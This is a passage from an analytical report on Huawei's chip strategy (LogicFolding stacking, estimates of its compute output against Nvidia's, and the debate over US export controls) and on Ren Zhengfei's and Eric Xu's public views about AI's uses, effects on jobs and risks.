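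Huawei shortens the chip's wires with a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a block of circuitry in half and stack the halves, so that some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the chip. In *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, Li and Ma (2026) compare this to turning a single-storey flat into a duplex. If a square block becomes two layers of half the area, each side is about 30 percent shorter, and the delay along a plain wire as long as a side falls by half. The layers need too many connections for the solder bumps that manufacturers use to stack memory, so Huawei has to join tiny copper pads directly, a process called hybrid bonding.

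Huawei's most ambitious target, for 2031, is a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4-nanometre process, according to Pan, Baptista and Hall (2026) of Reuters. Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) described the target as matching the performance of 1.4-nanometre chips, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Huawei would make such chips. Reuters' version is the safest because the transistors themselves would still be 5- to 7-nanometre types, and Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to be worse than a true 1.4-nanometre one in power efficiency, yield and cost.

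"Density" is also slightly misleading here because Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. A folded chip fits more transistors into a phone or a package, but it doesn't get more transistors out of each silicon wafer, which is a serious limitation for a company short of factory capacity.

### What the first folded chip can do

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, its first chip to use LogicFolding, in a folding phone on 7 September 2026. Huawei claims the chip fits 55 percent more transistors per unit of area on the same manufacturing process, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. It also claims cuts in power use of 41 percent for the fastest processor cores, 58 percent for graphics and 66 percent for the AI unit.

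The chip cannot deliver all of these gains in full at once. Epoch AI found that Huawei measured the 41 percent power saving with the new chip running at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts, against 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts for the old one. The separate claim of a 13 percent higher clock speed applies only at 1.1 volts. A circuit's switching power rises roughly with its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so the lower settings alone would cut power by about 39 percent. According to Huawei, the folding helps by letting the chip do the same work at those settings.

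Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, Liao Heng, said the world would understand how far the approach narrowed the gap once research firms had taken the phone chip apart (Ma, 2026, *Western chip giants could hit their limits*). The Chinese hardware reviewers Geekerwan later took it apart. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, calls the results impressive but likens the design to 3D V-Cache, a method the American company AMD uses to stack extra memory on a processor. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, adds that the lower layer is mostly cache (the chip's own fast memory) and input-output circuits.

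The chip works, and Huawei can make it for a commercial product, but it is a modest example of stacked logic. Epoch AI had also noted that Huawei folds only the most critical parts. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents behind the technique, which suggests that at least one American company takes it seriously.

### From a phone chip to an AI chip

Huawei's roadmap has no folded Ascend chip until 2030. The delay makes sense, because bigger chips are much harder to stack. Epoch AI supposes that 70 percent of phone-sized pieces of silicon, at 137 square millimetres, work. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre pieces would work. If Huawei bonds pieces without testing them first, both pieces in a stack have to work, so about half of the phone-sized stacks would work but only a little over 1 percent of the large ones. At about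 400 square millimetres, the size of the pieces in today's Ascend 950, 35 percent of single pieces and 12 percent of stacks would work.

Manufacturers can avoid part of this loss by testing the pieces first and bonding only the good ones. But Epoch AI says LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond whole wafers, which makes this selection impossible. Heat is also a problem, because the inner layer of a stack is hard to cool and an Ascend chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

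The density target is another problem. On Huawei's roadmap for its phone chips, density rises from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, then more slowly to 292 million by 2030. The target for 2031 is 400 million. Two full layers at the 2025 density would reach 310 million, so Huawei will need a third layer, a denser layout or both.

Ren presents this as a way around American restrictions, and for now it largely is. US rules don't restrict most bonding machines, and Huawei's partners can buy them from European firms. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year. But the rules cover some equipment for making the vertical connections that three or more layers need. Washington could also restrict the bonding machines, so Huawei's "only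 path" still depends on foreign suppliers.

Nvidia will keep improving its chips too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips, made on a 1.6-nanometre process, to stack logic in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend.

### How much compute Huawei makes

A country's AI companies need a large total amount of compute, so if Ren is right, Huawei's output should eventually reflect it. The most detailed estimate of that output is in Epoch AI's report on Huawei's roadmap to 2031, which puts Huawei's 2026 production at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei does not publish its production figures, so Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, calculates how many chips that memory could equip, and converts them into Nvidia H100s based on their specified speed. The last column below applies this conversion to each row.

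| Chip | Likely source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100 equivalents, which puts Huawei at 3.8 percent. The table also shows that Huawei is not yet self-reliant. Seven years after the first sanctions, more than two-fifths of its compute in 2026 comes from chips with foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

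Some of Epoch AI's inputs are uncertain. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, an estimate it calls "highly speculative", and assumes that 80 percent of China's stockpiled memory went to Huawei. Estimates for 2025 also varied widely. Rhodium Group, a research firm, cites an internal US government figure of 200,000 Ascend chips and outside projections of 700,000 or more, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the count includes silicon that Huawei obtained from TSMC.

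But the gap is too large for these doubts to matter much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei reaches only 6 percent. The total of 1.5 million chips also agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans. The real gap is probably wider, because the method leaves out Huawei's weaker software.

Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei also smuggled ten times that much memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11 percent. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory production grows eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, still less than Nvidia makes today. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants Washington to keep the controls, also argues that Huawei cannot catch up.

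### Did the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave China a push it would not otherwise have had. In *Backfire*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Balbontin (2025) argues that Huawei is more innovative now than before the sanctions, and that such measures often hurt American competitiveness more than China's. In this view, the US government underestimated Huawei's technology, its ability to replace American inputs and the support it would get from the Chinese state. Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025), after Nvidia had disclosed a $5.5 billion hit from restrictions on the H20. He has an obvious interest in ending the controls, but Nvidia did lose sales because of them.

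The evidence that sanctions spurred effort is strong. Huawei kept up its research spending when its revenue collapsed, and it is unlikely to have spent six years on LogicFolding if it could still have ordered chips from TSMC. Some of the effort would have come anyway, since Beijing launched Made in China 2025, its plan to replace foreign technology, four years before the US added Huawei to the Entity List, though a state plan does not usually make a company's survival depend on replacing that technology.

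More effort doesn't necessarily put China ahead of where it would have been without sanctions. Huawei's designers would probably still be using TSMC's best processes, as Nvidia's do. The closest thing to a test came when Huawei had to replace TSMC's silicon with SMIC's, and its next AI chip had less computing power than the one before. Ren's endorsement of Tau also suggests that sanctions haven't made Huawei stronger, because if they had, it would have more paths open to it than its competitors, not just one.

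The answer is less clear for China's factories. Without controls, SMIC could have bought better machines, but Huawei would have had less reason to give it orders or help it improve. Chinese memory makers might also have struggled to sell early, inferior products to a customer who could buy from Samsung. The controls may have left these suppliers further along than they would otherwise have been, but nobody has measured this. Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official, said in The Wire China (2025) that the Chinese "have not been able to get there yet" on advanced AI chips. She warned that easing the controls would help China become self-reliant, because its companies could use American chips while it developed its own.

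Ren has a better case if "stronger" means harder to cut off. A Huawei that still relied on TSMC and Intel would have better products, but Washington could stop them with one rule, as it did in 2020. Each Chinese replacement reduces that power, even when it performs worse than the original, and a government that expects a long conflict may decide that the lost performance is worth it.

It won't be clear until the 2030s or later whether China will also overtake the United States. Ren estimates that basic research takes 10 to 20 years or more to produce results, so research that Huawei began after the 2019 sanctions would start to do so around 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei may eventually catch up, but probably not by 2030.

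## What does Ren say AI is for, and does he see dangers in it?

In June 2025 Ren told the *People's Daily* that AI might be humanity's last technological revolution, with nuclear fusion as a possible exception, and that it would take decades or centuries to unfold. He didn't explain what he meant by "last", but he probably meant that no later technology would change society as much. The statistician I. J. Good made a stronger claim in 1965, that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, because it would invent everything else. If Ren had meant that, fusion would be one more of the machines' inventions, and he would have had no reason to set it apart.

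A slow revolution gives a country that is behind in chips time to catch up. Ren told the reporters not to worry, because China had many advantages. In Schneider's translation, he named hundreds of millions of young people, an excellent electricity supply and the world's most developed communications network.

Electricity is especially important to Huawei because its Ascend clusters need so much of it. Telecoms networks matter because much of China's spare power is in the west, while most users live in the east. Ren mentioned a government programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", in which western data centres do the computing and send back the results. He named electricity and telecoms networks again on 20 August 2026, when he met executives of Huaneng, a state-owned power company. According to Huaneng's statement, carried by Guancha (观察者网), he also thought the two companies could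 work together to coordinate computing with power supply.

But spare power doesn't help a company that can't get enough chips to use it, and links between distant cities are far slower than those within a cluster.

### Coal experts and algorithms

Ren also told the *People's Daily* that algorithms are in the hands of experts in electricity, infrastructure, coal and pharmaceuticals, not IT people. Taken literally, this is wrong, since software engineers write most of the code. He seems to mean that an engineer who knows nothing about coal doesn't know what is worth predicting or which measurements would help.

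Ren gave an example on 14 November 2025, when he met organisers, coaches and medallists of the ICPC, an international programming contest for university students. In the minutes, ICPC's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), he describes an AI model that predicts how much silicon the molten iron in a blast furnace will contain two hours later, so that operators can adjust the mix of fuel and ore. He put the efficiency gain at 1 percent. A programmer could build such a model, but would need a metallurgist to explain why silicon matters.

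In a talk at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Ren concluded that a technology company can make its money by supplying the computers if the valuable knowledge belongs to the customer. "We will only develop the underlying computing platform, not the applications," he said, in a translation by Asia Times. He compared the platform to black soil in which customers would grow their own products.

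Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, described the strategy more bluntly to newly hired graduates in a talk that Huawei released in September 2026. According to Zhou (2026) in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, Guo said Huawei's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. He said its strength lies less in having its own models than in helping customers build theirs and making any large model run efficiently on Huawei's hardware. He also expected rapid change in AI to weaken the hold of Nvidia's CUDA. Guo said Huawei currently assumes that AI may be the last technological revolution, so the phrase is now part of company planning as well as Ren's outlook.

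Huawei has not kept strictly to the platform. By November 2025 Ren listed foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) among its research areas, along with models for self-driving cars and a chat assistant called Celia. Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026) reports that Guo told the graduates that building competitive AI agents was "an important opportunity for us". He pointed to smartphones and driving, where data from each version helps Huawei improve the next. Huawei is itself the industry expert in these businesses, so Ren's principle arguably still holds.

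### General intelligence or coal mines

More than 110 coaches and contestants from over 30 countries attended the ICPC meeting at Huawei's Lianqiu Lake campus near Shanghai. The minutes, released three weeks later, are probably the fullest published account of Ren's views on AI, though he called himself an "amateur" on the subject.

A coach from Beijing, whose child was about to choose a university course, asked Ren how long it would take to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Ren gave no date, but said that the United States and China had different goals. He said the United States was exploring AGI and superintelligence to settle what it means to be human and what society will become, while China was studying how to use AI in real settings to create value and growth.

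Most of his examples came from heavy industry. In coal mines, software joins camera footage from long, narrow tunnels into a continuous live video so that operators on the surface can run the machinery. Models also predict gas explosions and floods. At the ports of Tianjin and Chancay, in Peru, machines load and stack containers without people on site. He also gave a medical example. In Tibetan herding areas, health workers scan patients' livers with a small ultrasound probe and send the data to Shenzhen, 3,000 kilometres away, for diagnosis. Because these uses depend on sending data over long distances, he told a German participant that communications technology was still more important to Huawei than AI.

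The South China Morning Post (2025) called the contrast with America a "subtle dig" and linked it to Huawei's own investment strategy. The link is plausible, but Ren was not simply being dismissive, since he told the same audience that American technology benefits humanity and that it was good for talented young Chinese to go to the United States. Still, the contrast oversimplifies both countries. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named general intelligence as a goal, and American companies sell a great deal of AI to industry.

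When a doctoral student from Princeton asked how Huawei would cope with its shortage of computing resources, Ren predicted that the world would soon have too much compute. Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) led with this prediction. Ren reasoned that chipmakers can plan several generations of supply, as Huawei had with the Ascend 950, 960 and 970, while nobody can predict demand. But demand could just as easily turn out higher than expected, and Huawei was still short of chips ten months later.

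Ren also didn't say how Huawei would get around its own constraints. In reply to a later question, he was more open about them than he had been with the *People's Daily*. He said that Huawei relied on itself only because it had no choice, and that it could not compete with companies that had access to global resources. Its chips were in many ways "at least one generation behind" those used by other Chinese companies, most of which could still buy American technology.

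### Where the 98 percent comes from

Ren told a professor from Belarus at the ICPC meeting that IT companies would contribute only 2 percent of the value AI creates. The other 98 percent would come from using it in industries such as mining, steelmaking and healthcare. He had been using these numbers since at least the Shanghai talk on 24 February 2023, but they meant something different then. In the Asia Times translation, he said AI platforms might directly contribute less than 2 percent to human society, "while 98% will serve the industrial and agricultural society". The article's own summary gives a third version, in which 98 percent of AI applications serve industry and agriculture and 2 percent serve consumers.

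Ren gave no calculation on either occasion, and his changing definitions suggest that he uses the figure to mean "nearly all". The general idea is sound, because the users of a new technology usually gain more from it than the firms that sell it, but his examples don't come close to establishing the ratio. He invited the audience to multiply a 0.1 percent improvement in sorting coal by 4 billion tonnes. Even if every mine achieved that gain and greater precision translated fully into extra coal, the result would be 4 million tonnes, worth about $400 million a year at $100 a tonne.

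Even if the ratio is right, 2 percent of a very large total could make a supplier rich, especially one that sells to every industry. Ren's advice to other countries also fits Huawei's interests. He told a student from Indonesia that the country's most urgent task was to lead in applications, not to compete in computing power or large models. That is sensible advice for a country without a chip industry, but following it means buying computing power from suppliers such as Huawei.

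Ren has at least been consistent in emphasising use. Qin (2024) reports that at an earlier ICPC meeting, in October 2024, Ren called the move towards AI unstoppable and compared it to Britain's invention of trains, textile machinery and steamships. Ren also said that the turning point of the present era was the application of AI.

### Jobs and retraining

Ren expects some people to lose their jobs to automation. At the ICPC meeting he imagined a factory that makes 100 units with workers and 120 without them. The country would be 20 units richer, and the state could retrain the workers for other jobs. He suggested giving laid-off workers education vouchers and turning empty schools and factories into training centres.

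He said that AI tools had already cut software engineers' workload by about 30 percent and might cut it by 60 to 70 percent in the future. He asked why China was not automating faster and answered that China needed a slower pace to keep society stable, which is an unusual position for someone who sells automation. He also admitted that sharing the new wealth and finding work for people who had lost their jobs were unsolved problems.

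Vouchers would pay for the training but wouldn't guarantee a job afterwards. Ren's factory example depends on other employers needing workers, which is less likely if many industries automate at once. He didn't say how much the programme would cost or who would pay.

In an apparently AI-generated article from August 2026, 手机风向标, an account on the Chinese portal Sina, claimed that 70 percent of China's software engineering jobs face replacement and presented this alongside Ren's meeting with Huaneng. Huaneng did not mention jobs in its statement. The figure most likely comes from an estimate Ren gave nine months earlier, where 70 percent was the top of a range for workload rather than jobs.

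Ren did not forecast how many programmers would lose their jobs, and a smaller workload does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. If a program takes 70 percent less work to write, the same engineers can write more than three times as many. Whether companies employ fewer engineers then depends on how much more software they want.

### The atomic bomb at Davos

Ren's longest public discussion of AI's dangers was on 21 January 2020, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He appeared with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in a session moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*. The World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans* (2020) describes Ren's and Harari's views of technology as "starkly different".

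Harari warned that governments and companies would soon be able to "hack" people. With enough data, computing power and biological knowledge, they could understand people better than people understand themselves, and so manipulate their choices. He feared that neither democracy nor the free market would survive this.

Ren compared AI with the atomic bomb to reassure people. As a child, he said, he had seen people around the world living in fear of the bomb, yet atomic technology was later used to generate electricity and treat disease. "There's no need to panic about AI today," he concluded, according to Huawei's transcript of the session, *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020). He thought that AI at that stage could do less harm than the bomb, and that people had always managed to use new technology for good because most of them want a good life.

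The bomb is odd evidence for this, because it killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and avoiding another nuclear attack has taken treaties, inspections and some luck. Harari replied that governments cooperated on nuclear weapons because everyone could see that nobody would win an all-out war. He said the danger from AI is less obvious and some governments believe they can win the race, so they have less reason to agree on limits.

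Ren's other reassurance was that Huawei studied only "weak AI", which he defined as working in a closed system with clear rules and complete information. Chess fits this definition, but Ren gave driving as an example, and a car on a public road never has complete information. His reassurance is also weaker now that Huawei researches foundation models and sells chips for training them.

Ren agreed with Harari that there should be rules about "what we can research and what we can't", so that people could control how AI develops. He didn't say which research he would forbid or who would enforce the rules. He also recalled asking in an article what would happen if semiconductors were combined with genetics. He said *The Economist* had cut the line, and that he had agreed at once because the subject was so complicated.

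Ren said little about the most uncomfortable questions. When Minton Beddoes asked whether Huawei already knew people better than they knew themselves, he talked about understanding mines. When she asked about autonomous weapons, he said he was no military expert, and added that if everyone could make weapons they would be no more special than sticks. That ignores the harm that many people could do with cheap weapons. He called job losses a social problem for governments to solve with the extra wealth, but did not propose retraining programmes or slower automation at the time.

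### Ren on risk since 2020

The later record is limited. At the ICPC meeting, Ren mentioned Harari's book *Nexus*, about how AI may change society, but said only that the young people in the room might find out in 20 years whether its predictions were right. He said Huawei looks three to five years ahead, while leading scientists and visionaries study the next 10 to 20 years, and sociologists and anthropologists can study the thousand years from 2045. He also said AI was developing too fast for him to know where it was heading.

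That is more uncertain than anything he said at Davos, but it isn't a warning. In the minutes, he doesn't mention people losing control of AI systems, or criminals or governments misusing them, and he doesn't return to the idea of limits on research. Nobody at the meeting asked him about these things directly. The closest question came from the professor from Belarus, who asked whether some places should stay free of AI. Ren praised Belarusian work on cooling chips and gave his 98 percent figure. His *New York Times* interview of October 2026, as Stan reports it, was mainly about sanctions and chips.

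Ren may worry about these dangers in private, but his public silence on them is notable because he spoke about AI more often in 2025 and 2026 than before, while the systems became far more capable.

### Eric Xu's case for speeding up

Xu, another Huawei leader, has addressed the dangers directly. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate and slow down their most advanced work. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it and Elon Musk agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang said safety and speed were compatible, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site. Five days later, at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, a journalist asked Xu about the American calls for a slowdown.

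Xu replied that American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, so they might see risks that Chinese companies could not. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers may need to go faster until they "could also feel the risks from AI development". He added that companies had to balance development against managing the risk. In the version Huawei published on 5 October, he also says that they must at least make sure AI does good and not evil.

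Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, supports Xu's premise. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs", because American progress is faster and closer to the frontier. But it doesn't follow that Chinese companies should speed up, since they can learn about dangerous behaviour from American reports and test for it in the models they already have. A company that waits until it encounters a danger itself will already have built the dangerous system. Xu's company also sells the chips that Chinese developers would need to go faster.

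Chinese officials were less inclined to wait. On 14 September China released the third version of its AI safety governance framework, which updates its risk classification and recommends safeguards. The next day, according to the Chinese political news account 政知见, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly measures against loss of control had to improve. Officials at a regional meeting in Guangxi that week still agreed that risk was no reason to give up developing AI. Their position resembles Xu's call for balance, but it doesn't require Chinese developers to reach the American frontier before taking precautions.

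Xu was not speaking for Ren, who has made no known public statement on Amodei's proposal. Ren's closest remark on pace was about automating slowly for the sake of social stability. He was talking about how quickly factories and mines replace their workers, and he has not said whether developers should also slow down in building more powerful models.
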